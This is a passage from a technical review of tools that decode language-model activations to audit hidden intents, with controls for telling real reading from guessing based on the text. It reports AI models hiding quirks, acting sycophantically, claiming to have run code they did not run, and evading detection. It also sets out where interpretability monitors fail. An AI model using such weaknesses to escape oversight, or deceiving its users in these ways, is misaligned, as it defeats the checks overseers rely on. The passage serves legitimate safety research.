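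Mixing unrelated text into the training data seemed to remedy this. In their experiments, even one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones greatly weakened the traces, although in some models it also weakened the planted belief. Cywiński and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated chat data to address the problem when they trained their Taboo and gender models.

Later work makes this remedy look less reliable. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to plant three quirks, including a preference for Italian food. They tuned the training so that nearly all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often, because a stronger quirk would be easier to detect. They then mixed equal amounts of unrelated data into the training data. Activation oracles became clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons, clearly more accurate in two, and about as accurate as before in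 the other four.

How the model acquired the quirk made a bigger difference. Szablewski and colleagues mixed quirk examples into OLMo's original preference training, which is closer to how a real model might acquire an unwanted trait. The resulting models were among the hardest for oracles to read. The team also trained fresh models on the outputs of models that already had a quirk. Oracle accuracy averaged 16.3% on these models, compared with 41.1% on those trained directly, although the quirks were about equally strong.

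This supports the objection, at least for standard organisms, but it also suggests that testers can answer it by building harder organisms. The exact numbers warrant some caution because the models were small, the quirks were harmless, and the main results came from oracles that read the difference between a model and its original. An auditor often has no suitable original to compare with. When oracles read only the Italian-food models themselves, accuracy was roughly the same for all the training methods.

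Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that careless fine-tuning can also damage a model, which may make it harder to read. They examined 19 of the OLMo organisms with the logit lens, a simple technique that lists the words an activation promotes. It revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A decoder works differently and may not follow the same pattern, but the result means that a tester can't assume every organism is too easy to read.

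Wang and colleagues recommend checking whether a model organism shows the planted behavior, keeps its knowledge and conversational ability, and still resembles the original model in its reasoning and activations. Most of the earlier studies they surveyed had measured the behavior and only one or two of the other properties. They propose repairing a damaged organism by averaging its weights with the original model's. This restores some of its normal abilities but can weaken the planted behavior, so the tester has to measure both again.

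If planted intents are usually easier to read than acquired ones, success on them is weaker evidence than failure. A decoder that misses well-established intents in healthy organisms is unlikely to do better on subtle ones, but high recovery on standard organisms may not carry over to a real audit. This affects what an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. Suppose the initial probability of a hidden intent is 10%, and the decoder recovers 90% of the intents planted in organisms. If that rate carried over, an audit that found nothing would lower the probability to 1.1%. If the recovery rate on acquired intents were lower by a factor of 2.5, like oracle accuracy on the second-generation models, the rate would be 36%, and the same audit result would lower the probability only to 6.6%.

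Behaviors that nobody planted could give a more direct check. Gemma 3 27B tends to write distressed replies after several turns of conversation. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, which researchers discovered through a large automated search for prompts. Kane and colleagues used both behaviors to test their fine-tuning method, and a tester could also use them to test decoders. The true answer would cover only what the model does, because nobody knows why it does it. If a search finds no sign of a behavior, as with angry outbursts in Qwen, the model may still have it.

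## Does the decoder read the activations or guess from the text?

Once testers confirm that a model organism has the intent it is supposed to have, they know the right answer, but a decoder can give that answer without reading the intent from the activations. It can do this through text inversion, which means reconstructing nearby text from the activations and answering from that text alone. It can also answer from its own stored knowledge, because it is usually a copy of the target model and contains most of the same facts.

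In the Claude Mythos Preview audit, for example, the verbalizer referred to avoiding detection. That may be an accurate reading of the activations, but an engineer who had seen only the self-deleting code in the transcript might have reached the same conclusion. Auditors already have the transcript, so they need to know what the decoder adds to it.

Training encourages text inversion. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, note that about 600,000 of an activation oracle's million training examples ask for words just before or after the read site. NLA training creates a similar incentive, because repeating the text behind an activation helps the reconstructor. Bazzani and Mossing trained a variant that reads 12 consecutive positions, and its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for a standard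 NLA. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the NLA itself, so copying could account for most of the NLA's score.

If $x$ is the text that the target model processed, a decoder that only inverts text satisfies

$$p(a\mid h,q)=p(a\mid x,q)$$

for every activation $h$, question $q$ and answer $a$. It will therefore give the same answers about any two models that process the same text, even if one has a hidden intent and the other doesn't.

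### Questions that the text already answers

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls information privileged if an observer can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. The paper examines whether a test that earlier researchers used on decoders requires any privileged information.

The test has 3,636 items in six categories. In one category, the target model processes text about a country and the decoder has to name the country's currency. Li and colleagues tried Patchscopes and a LatentQA decoder, both using Llama 3.1 8B to read activations from another copy of the same model. Their text-only baseline was an ordinary copy of Llama that received the original text and the question. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

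| What the question asks for | LatentQA decoder | Text-only baseline | Text reconstructed from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

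The LatentQA decoder and the baseline both averaged 0.64. Patchscopes averaged only 0.38, even though it had one attempt for each layer of the decoder and was scored correct if any attempt was right. With Ministral 8B in place of Llama, the baseline scored 0.68 and the LatentQA decoder 0.61.

The tie on Llama depends on counting all six categories equally, although one has 36 items and another has 1,344. Weighting them by size puts the decoder ahead by 0.71 to 0.66, because it did better on the two large categories about athletes. This lead may have nothing to do with internal states, since a LatentQA decoder has learned to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before it gets to the answer. A decoder could score 0.64 on this test from the text alone.

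It could do so only if the activations preserve the text, which Li and colleagues checked in a second experiment. They trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct text from layer 15 activations. Given the activations from every token, it reconstructed the test items with a score of 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructions alone, and its scores (last column of the table) were almost identical to the baseline's.

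A single activation preserves much less. The better of two inverters scored only 13 on BLEU, and it tended to keep a sentence's structure but lose its details. For example, it changed a team's move to "Pizza Hut Park in 2005" to "the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Text inversion is therefore easiest for decoders that receive many activations at once, although an NLA that reads one activation can still recover the gist.

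*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) makes inversion a separate step. One model reconstructs text from an activation without seeing any question, and another answers from the reconstruction. A tester could use such a system to measure how well inversion alone performs at a particular read site. A decoder that reads more than the text should answer better than this baseline. The test has a small loophole, because a reconstruction might carry some information about the model's internal state along with the text. Li and colleagues think this unlikely when the inverter is trained only to copy the text exactly.

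### When the decoder and the target know different facts

Li and colleagues invented 72 people to separate information stored in the decoder from information stored in the target model. They gave each person six attributes, including a country, a favorite food and a favorite sport. They then trained target models on about 36,000 biographies and interviews of these people, while the decoders had no access to these texts. In the test, the target received only "My name is" and a name, and the decoder had to supply one of that person's attributes.

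The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. The fantasy version uses made-up names and attributes, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

On the original version, the LatentQA decoder named the right country 72% of the time, twice the text-only baseline's 36%. On the shuffled version, its accuracy fell to 3%. On the fantasy version, it was zero for all six attributes, although the target completed sentences about the invented people with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute. A tester who used only the original version would have concluded that the decoder was reading the target's knowledge.

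Li and colleagues also scored the decoder's answers about the shuffled model against the original attributes, which the target had not learned. Accuracy on countries rose from 3% to 94%. The decoder had evidently recovered the names from the activations and then guessed the countries from the names, combining both shortcuts.

Another experiment reversed the mismatch by pairing a decoder that had learned fantasy facts with an ordinary Llama that hadn't. A faithful decoder would have scored zero. This one averaged 27% across the six attributes, compared with 24% when a similar decoder read a target that had learned the facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible values in these experiments, so a decoder that had learned the values would get some answers right by luck. Even so, its accuracy didn't depend on whether the target had learned the facts.

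These experiments used small models and a decoder with fairly narrow training. The activations may also have contained little information for any decoder to find. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from the model with the ten-value attributes, and the probes reached only 18% to 38%.

Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled test with 100 people to see whether the broader training of activation oracles would help. It helped somewhat. Oracles for three open models answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with 5% for models without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The fine-tuned open models had themselves learned the facts unreliably. They answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance when the same questions were rephrased as yes-or-no.

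This is reasonable evidence that oracles can read some knowledge that exists only in the target's weights. A stricter comparison would run the same oracle on activations from a model that had never learned about these people. Oracle training might make a model better at guessing common foods and sports, and an untrained model can't show how much of the 14% comes from that.

### Identical tokens, different internal states

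Jakkli and colleagues considered fine-tuned model organisms unrealistic, so they mostly tested the published oracles on the ordinary reasoning of Qwen3-32B. They designed several tests in which reconstructing nearby text would not help the oracle.

For one test, they wrote 25 pairs of problems. One version of each problem was complete, giving the length and width of a swimming pool, for example, while the other left out something the model needed. They took 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", from the reasoning about the complete problems and spliced each one into the model's reasoning about the incomplete version. They then gave the oracle the activations from these identical tokens in both contexts and asked it whether the model was missing any information.

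The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing and 57% of the time when something was, and it never correctly identified what was missing. When the model reasoned about the incomplete problem in its own words, the rate rose to 78%, so the oracle was probably responding to the words. Alternatively, a few neutral tokens may contain no trace of the missing information. A probe trained on the same activations could help distinguish these explanations.

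The sycophancy test did include a probe. Jakkli and colleagues found about 200 questions in a dataset of ethical dilemmas where a hint about the user's preference reliably flipped the model's answer, and the model's reasoning defended the new answer without mentioning the preference. They scored the oracle and the probe by AUC, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen sycophantic case above a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. The oracle scored around 0.55 at most, or 0.60 when it received the whole reply, while the probe scored 0.77.

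However, Jakkli and colleagues tested the probe on its own training examples, so it may have memorized them. They describe a dataset of only ten prompts with the hint and ten without. With so few cases, an AUC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.13, so the oracle could be guessing or could be moderately good.

In another experiment, Jakkli and colleagues tested the oracle on 2,300 moments when the model stopped and reconsidered its reasoning. The oracle's explanation was correct and specific in about 10% of them. About 5% remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. They then edited the reasoning before some of these moments to give the model a different reason to reconsider, while keeping the tokens at the read site the same.

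In 8 of 15 edited cases, the oracle's explanation changed correctly, but each time it repeated a keyword from just before the read site. In one case, the original reasoning checked 17 × 23 with an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked only the last digit. The oracle then reported uncertainty about the result "beyond the last digit". Text inversion would produce this answer, but so would accurately reading a model that had doubts about the sentence it had just written. In the other seven cases, the oracle either kept its old explanation or gave a wrong new one, which is clearer evidence against it.

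Jakkli and colleagues also tried to extract politically sensitive facts that Chinese models have learned but give false answers about. The oracle could produce such facts, but its answers were as good or better when it received no activations. An oracle for Qwen is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it had already learned the same facts, and the fine-tuning seems to have made it less likely to censor them.

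Decoders do much better on secret-word models. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied published NLAs to three fine-tuned versions of each of four base models, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". All three versions received the same prompts, which contained none of these words. On identical text, the NLA's descriptions named the model's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion can't explain this difference because the text was the same, and the NLA's general knowledge can't explain it because that knowledge doesn't indicate which of the three models the NLA is reading.

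An experiment by Jakkli and colleagues suggests why these models are easier. They added a weak vector for the concept of pirates to the target's activations, and the oracle detected it before the target's text visibly changed. Narrow fine-tuning may have a similar effect if it adds a constant signal to the activations, and the traces that Minder and colleagues found suggest it does. So there is good evidence that decoders can read a strong, persistent signal that isn't in the text, but much weaker evidence that they can read temporary states of an ordinary model, such as doubt or deference to a user.

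### Thresholds and short inputs

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of these poor results came from how Jakkli and colleagues used the oracles. Nanda co-authored both the critical study and this reply.

Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On one sycophancy task, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. But it assigned a higher probability to "Yes" in the sycophantic cases, with an AUC of 0.83. A tester who looked only at the final answers would have missed this strong signal.

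This doesn't fully explain the earlier sycophancy result, because the 0.55 and 0.60 that Jakkli and colleagues reported were already AUCs. A poor threshold could have lowered those scores only if they came from yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities. The 0.83 shows that an oracle can do well on a task of this kind, but we can't tell from the AUC alone whether it used anything beyond the text.

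Bauer and colleagues also object that an oracle needs more than a few activations to explain something like a change of mind, since the relevant information may be spread over dozens of tokens. When Qwen3-8B was about to reconsider, the original oracle's explanations scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The oracle matched a text-only baseline when given activations from about 20 tokens and beat it at 50.

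Longer inputs also make text inversion easier, but inversion can't fully explain the oracle's lead, because the baseline was Qwen3-8B with the full text. Another possible reason is that the oracle had trained on many questions about what a text or a model was doing, and the baseline hadn't.

A fairer baseline would be a model trained the same way as the oracle, but given the text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this early in their project and found that it performed about as well as the oracle, though they are too unsure of the result to present it as strong evidence. If the result is right, oracles could still show whether a particular activation contains some information, but they would be no more useful for monitoring than a model that reads the text.

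Such a tie would not be surprising on an ordinary target model, because the text reader is a copy of the target and can form much the same activations when it reads the same text. A decoder has the best chance of adding something when the target has a secret in its weights that the copy doesn't have.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, made a much larger comparison with a text-only baseline on ordinary models. They collected unexpected behaviors and edited the prompts to find what caused them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30. They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 transcripts and proposed edits, and asked it to predict whether each edit would change the behavior.

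Opus, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted no better with activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. An overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings didn't help. The NLA's descriptions usually covered both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behavior, but they explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Relevant descriptions may therefore add nothing to what a capable reader can infer from the transcript. This result doesn't imply that decoders can't reveal secrets, because the activations may contain little information about what would happen under a different prompt.

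### AObench and the improved recipe

Bauer and colleagues designed AObench, a benchmark for activation oracles, to limit the benefits of text inversion. Its 11 tasks include detecting sycophancy, secret words, missing information and imminent changes of mind. Others require the oracle to predict numbers in an arithmetic problem, or the answer the model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning. Several tasks check whether the oracle's statements are specific and plausible.

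One task, "Not Just Reading Tokens", is similar to the test with the spliced fragments. It gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ in a meaningful way. This tests whether the oracle uses anything beyond those tokens, but the answers can differ without being correct. The oracle could also produce different answers by reconstructing earlier text from the activations, which carry information from earlier positions.

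The improved recipe makes four changes to oracle training. The most important is to replace the LatentQA questions with ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude splits a piece of the target's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part, aiming for one that is hard to answer from the text of the first part but might plausibly be answerable from the activations. The recipe also trains the oracle on text that the target model wrote itself, supplies activations from five neighboring layers, and adds them to the oracle's own activations at twice the strength.

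Together, these changes raised the average AObench score from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale adjusted for guessing. Replacing the questions alone raised it to 0.310. The score improved on most tasks, and Bauer and colleagues highlight a large gain on "Not Just Reading Tokens". But they describe the overall gains in capability as marginal and the gains in ease of use as substantial. Some tasks reward specific, well-phrased answers, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean that the oracle extracts more from the activations.

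### Five controls, in order

The controls below start with the easiest to run. If one gives a disqualifying result, the tester doesn't need to run the rest until the decoder or the task has changed.

1. **Text-only baseline.** Give a language model the full transcript and the same question, without activations. If it names the intent as often as the decoder does, the success is no evidence that the decoder read anything beyond the text. The baseline should be at least as capable as the decoder and have had similar training. To show that the decoder helps auditors, it also has to beat the best text reader they could use. On the latent-knowledge tests by Bazzani and Mossing, for example, Qwen3-8B with NLA descriptions did much worse than Claude Opus 4.8 with the text alone.

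2. **No activations.** Ask the decoder the same question with its activation slots left empty. If it still names the intent about as often, the answer is coming from its own knowledge or from the question. Li and colleagues showed how easily a question can supply an answer. The target had processed text about a New Zealand coin, but the question asserted that the currency must be the shekel, and the LatentQA decoder agreed. A decoder that fails without activations has passed only a weak test, because it may never have encountered empty slots in training and may simply produce nonsense.

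3. **Activations from another conversation.** Supply real activations that have no connection with the intent. The success doesn't count if the decoder reports the intent about as often as before. On arithmetic problems with answers as different as −8,369 and 138, the oracle that Jakkli and colleagues tested kept predicting "10" and "12", so an occasional correct "10" would have meant nothing. If the model carries its secret into every conversation, the activations for this control have to come from a model without that secret.

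   With several secret-word models, the tester can calculate how much the decoder favors the right one. If $M_{ij}$ is the share of descriptions of model $i$ that mention the secret of model $j$, and there are $n$ models, the net recovery of secret $j$ is

   $$S_j=M_{jj}-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i\neq j}M_{ij}$$

If the value is near zero, the success doesn't count, however large $M_{jj}$ is. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports these shares for a set of secret-word models. Wrong words were generally rare, but "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B models that had a different secret. Without this control, "book" would have looked like one of the easiest secrets to read.

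4. **Same text with a different state.** Run the model with the intent and a version without it on exactly the same tokens, including the same replies, and decode the same positions. If the decoder gives the same answer about both, it hasn't detected the difference between them. Its answers also have to be correct, since random variation would make them differ too. Changing the model is a stricter control than changing the earlier conversation, because it rules out inversion of the whole text. The comparison by Torrielli and colleagues meets this standard.

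5. **A decoder that lacks the relevant knowledge.** Plant something in the target that the decoder could not know or easily guess. A claimed success fails if accuracy drops to the level of guessing when only the target has the knowledge, or if the decoder's answers follow its own beliefs where the two conflict. A probe should first confirm that the activations contain the information. Using a decoder from another model family isn't a practical way to run this control. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral decoder on Llama's activations, it scored no more than 0.20 in any of their six categories. It is easier to change what the target knows.

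A decoder may guess at hidden intents from what it already knows about how AI models misbehave. For example, it may mention avoiding detection whenever it encounters suspicious code because that is a familiar explanation. To check for this, a tester could train two models to write the same suspicious code, one to avoid detection and the other for an unusual reason that the code doesn't reveal. If the decoder says both models are avoiding detection, its correct answer about the first isn't evidence that it read the activations.

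## False statements and unsupported claims

A decoder could score perfectly on a set of deceptive models by describing every activation as a plan to deceive the user, but it would be useless because it would describe an honest model the same way. Recovery is measured only on models that have a hidden intent, so it doesn't show how often a decoder reports an intent that isn't there. It also doesn't show how many of the other statements in a successful description are false.

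### Harmless models that look suspicious

To measure false accusations, a tester needs a matched harmless model for each model organism. The two should share a base model, a training method and as much visible behavior as possible, and differ only in intent. A model trained to do the same suspicious thing for an innocent reason is a better match than the original model before fine-tuning, because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces of its own and the decoder may be responding to those. If a decoder labels 90% of the deceivers and 85% of the harmless models as deceptive, it barely distinguishes between them.

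The harmless cases have to look suspicious because detectors often respond to subject matter. Denamganaï cites linear probes that separated deceptive from honest responses almost perfectly but also flagged some scenarios that discussed deception without being deceptive.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the NLA to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. As a control, they applied it to 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations, and the researchers took this 4% as an approximate noise floor. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those the model never voiced suspicion. But two flags in 50 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result only slightly above 5% is weak evidence that the model suspected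 a test.

They also made closer matches by rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more natural. One multiple-choice chemistry problem became a casual message from someone who had just run the analysis in a lab. The rate of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within noise. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that such comparisons show only that something in the activations differs between the two kinds of prompt. It might be a belief about being tested or the artificial style of the prompt. Prompts that are artificial for some other reason, such as homework exercises, would help distinguish the two.

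Bazzani and Mossing report a false-positive rate of about 1% for their fabrication test, which looks for signs that a model represents its own made-up result as false. They measured this rate on transcripts where the model had made nothing up. Every recovery figure should come with a false-positive rate.

### Themes and details

Harmless controls don't reveal when a decoder gets the general behavior right but the details wrong. Suppose a model hides a file from an automated grader, but the decoder's output describes the model hiding it from the user. A judge looking for concealment would mark the output correct, but an auditor who believed it would investigate the wrong thing.

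Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied which statements NLAs tend to get wrong. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and check them against the text. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the text. For example, the NLA correctly said that one passage was about Korean historical records, but it also referred to a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage didn't mention.

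The researchers also decoded the last ten tokens of each text. Claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they had also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

These patterns support the researchers' advice to read NLA descriptions for recurring themes. They help less in deciding whether a model has bad intent, because innocent and malicious explanations often share a theme. For example, "thinking about the grader" fits both a model trying to meet a task's requirements and one trying to cheat. The analysis also covered only claims about the input text, and nobody knows whether claims about a model's motives follow the same patterns.

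A question can also mislead a decoder, as the one about the shekel did. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, the oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers found such inventions harder to recognize than those in NLA descriptions, which are not written in response to a question.

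### Reconstruction as a check on single claims

Reconstruction error gives a weak check for false claims in an NLA's output. A claim that doesn't reflect the activation should contribute little to reconstructing it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims increased the error more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for individual texts were noisy.

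Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction does not test whether a description is true. In their example, a description contains a list of words linked to the activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", followed by a claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would barely change the score.

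They also offer a different explanation for the deletion results, in which false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated false claims. The reconstructor may work better when the wording indicates roughly the right kind of activation, and true claims would then do best because they are usually the closest match. This explanation fits the data well, but it doesn't imply that claims about motives never help the reconstruction. If an activation represents a motive, naming that motive should improve the reconstruction.

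A more demanding check is to edit a claim and see whether the target model's behavior changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to complete as a couplet. The NLA's description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. About half the time, the couplet changed as intended, usually ending in "mouse" or "house".

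In another experiment, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and adding the resulting difference vector made the model choose odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited content influences the model, but point out that the added vector may work like an instruction, so the result doesn't show that the model originally believed even numbers would be rewarded. The test is still worth running on any claim an audit depends on, because a successful edit is evidence that the claim concerns something the model uses. A failed edit could just mean that the edit was made at the wrong layer.

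### Identification and discrimination

Denamganaï gives the most direct measurement of the gap between identification and discrimination. Identification means telling which of several activations a description belongs to, while discrimination means telling a true description of an activation from a false one. An auditor needs discrimination, but NLA training rewards only reconstruction and never compares a description with a false alternative.

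The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In place of a human reader, Denamganaï used the NLA's own reconstructor, which scores a candidate description $c$ by how closely its reconstruction matches the true activation $h$:

$$\text{score}(c)=\cos\big(AR(c),\,h\big)$$

This favors the NLA, because the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer and the score uses the true activation, which a human reader never sees.

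For each of 40 conversations, one test compared the NLA's description with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The NLA's description won all 320 comparisons. A second test compared it with versions that changed one claim. One description, for example, made nine claims about a conversation, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and the altered version changed "trademark" to "copyright". A judge model screened out rewrites that kept the meaning, such as "advantages" for "benefits". Against the altered versions, the original won only 60.2% of comparisons over 35 conversations, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The 95% interval, 47% to 73%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. Versions with two or four false claims were about as hard to reject.

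The geometry explains how both results can hold. The reconstruction typically misses the true activation by an angle of about 22°. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by about 1.6°, almost at right angles to the existing error. If the move is exactly perpendicular, the new error $\theta'$ satisfies

$$\cos\theta'=\cos 22^\circ\,\cos 1.6^\circ$$

so it rises only to about 22.06°. This agrees with the average increase of 0.06° that Denamganaï measured for one-claim rivals. Substituting a description of another conversation increased the error by almost 24°, which is why identification was so easy. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78°, so the reconstructor penalized a true description in new words far more than a false one in nearly the same words.

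There are several reasons not to read 60.2% as the NLA's accuracy. The experiment assumes that the original description is true, although NLAs often make false claims. When the original claim is false, both descriptions are false and the expected score is 50%. If half the original claims were false, an overall score of 60.2% would imply about 70% on the other half. The cosine score may also miss information in the reconstructor's output. On the easier task of separating original descriptions from superficially altered ones, a small classifier trained on that output scored 0.90, compared with 0.53 for the cosine score. Denamganaï has not tested the classifier on the one-claim rivals. Finally, the sample is small and covers only one NLA. The experiment does establish that a description can identify its activation perfectly even when its reconstruction score is almost no help in detecting a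 false claim.

Anyone who reads the conversation could see whether it was about trademarks or copyright. Model organisms allow a more relevant test, in which the rival statements concern the model's intent. For the AuditBench model that subtly favors Russia's interests, the tester could write one true statement of the intent and several rivals that name other countries. A judge who sees only the decoder's output would then choose among them. The tester should also have the judge choose without any decoder output. If the judge still does better than chance, the true statement is easier to guess than its rivals, and the tester needs to rewrite the statements.

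### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, asks how many of an NLA's specific claims affect the reconstruction at all. The procedure begins by putting the reconstruction score on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If $\hat h$ is the reconstruction from description $z$, and $f$ is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations that don't belong together, the score is

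$$\tilde r(z)=\frac{\cos(\hat h,h)-f}{1-f}$$

A language model then changes a single claim $c$ to a false alternative, producing the description $z_{\neg c}$, and the reconstructor scores it again. The effect of the claim is the drop in the score:

$$\Delta\tilde r(c)=\tilde r(z)-\tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

If the drop exceeds a threshold, Dingeto calls the claim grounded. This means only that the reconstruction depends on the claim, which can still be false.

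The edits need checking. Dingeto tried one model as an editor that changed only the intended claim 68% of the time. Most of its other edits also rewrote surrounding material, which made claims look about seven times more important than they were. Dingeto used a different model for the published results, and its edits were valid 99% of the time.

Descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored well, at 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a lower threshold and 1.6% at a higher one. Paraphrasing the descriptions preserved 89% of the score, while masking their content words preserved only 4%. The reconstructor evidently relied on the general meaning of a description and very little on any particular detail.

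The figure of about 2% is a lower bound, because the reconstruction score is insensitive. In a related check with a topic known to be in the activation, the method detected it only 28% of the time. If the flip test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%, but the checks differ enough that this is only a rough guide. One reason for the insensitivity may be the geometry Denamganaï describes, in which a small edit can move the reconstruction without noticeably increasing its error. Redundancy may be another. If three phrases in a description imply that a text is Korean, changing one may have little effect.

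Many of the details may not be in the activation. Linear probes on the same activations recovered specific facts about a third as well as the general topic. This would help explain confabulation, because the NLA writes specific sentences whether or not the activation contains specific information. Some of the missing facts may appear in later layers. Dingeto used the model's own output layer to look for the true values where the NLA had given wrong ones. The true values ranked among the top 50 words 0.6% of the time at the NLA's layer and 10.1% of the time near the end of the model.

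### Private codes

Claims that do affect the reconstruction can still be false. To study this, Dingeto trained small models on made-up stories in which every fact is known. Each story names a person, a place and an object before the read site, and an activity and an ending after it. An NLA then describes the activation at the read site.

In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description put her at a market carrying a mirror and scored 0.94. Both details were false, but replacing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, while replacing the correct name "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01. The score also depended on the false claim that Mia goes on to paint. The story had not yet mentioned any activity at the read site, so the activation could not have contained that information.

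Dingeto calls such words private codes. Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they can come to use "market" in a way that helps recover the activation but has nothing to do with markets. These codes appeared in all five standard training runs.

An independent reconstructor, which has never trained on the verbalizer's output, can expose a code. In the coded parts of the story, between 53% and 89% of claims affected the score with the original reconstructor, but only between 8% and 23% did with the independent one. True claims still affected the score, though they should have lost their influence too if the new reconstructor had simply been worse.

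It is unclear whether the NLAs that auditors use have codes of this kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, and this reduction did not grow during training. Denamganaï had an outside model reword descriptions and found a median loss of 2.1% of the distance to another activation's description, compared with 15.2% for shuffling the words. The loss exceeded 25% for 5% of the rewordings, and nothing in their text distinguished them from the rest.

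These results are evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. They are weaker evidence against codes like the one in the Mia story, because a faithful paraphrase would preserve the false statement that she is at a market. An independent reconstructor is a better test for those. The closest evidence on released NLAs is an experiment by Anurin, described by Denamganaï, in which one model's reconstructor was given descriptions written by another model's verbalizer. The descriptions remained usable, but the swap lost the equivalent of 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Some of that loss may come from differences between the models rather than private conventions.

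### NLAs that start from false explanations

An NLA's first training examples are descriptions written by Claude, and later training may not correct Claude's errors. Zhang and Turner (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by starting one NLA from ordinary descriptions and another from deliberately implausible ones. Denamganaï reports that the two reconstructed activations almost equally well, explaining 70% and 68% of the variance. A language model judged 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the other's.

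Reinforcement learning had raised the implausible NLA's rate only from 0.08%, and it had lowered the ordinary NLA's rate from 21%. That decline is worse than the flat trend Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found for Opus 4.6, and the difference could be due to model size, the training setup or the judge. The absolute percentages depend heavily on how strict the judge was. The comparison between the two NLAs is more robust, and it means that a tester who looked only at reconstruction quality could not tell which NLA had learned from nonsense. A false description can reconstruct well if it is false in a consistent way, because the reconstructor can learn which activations each falsehood goes with.

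### Training the target model to stay readable

Dingeto first tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward went up, but results on the independent flip test did not improve. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences in ways that raised the reward.

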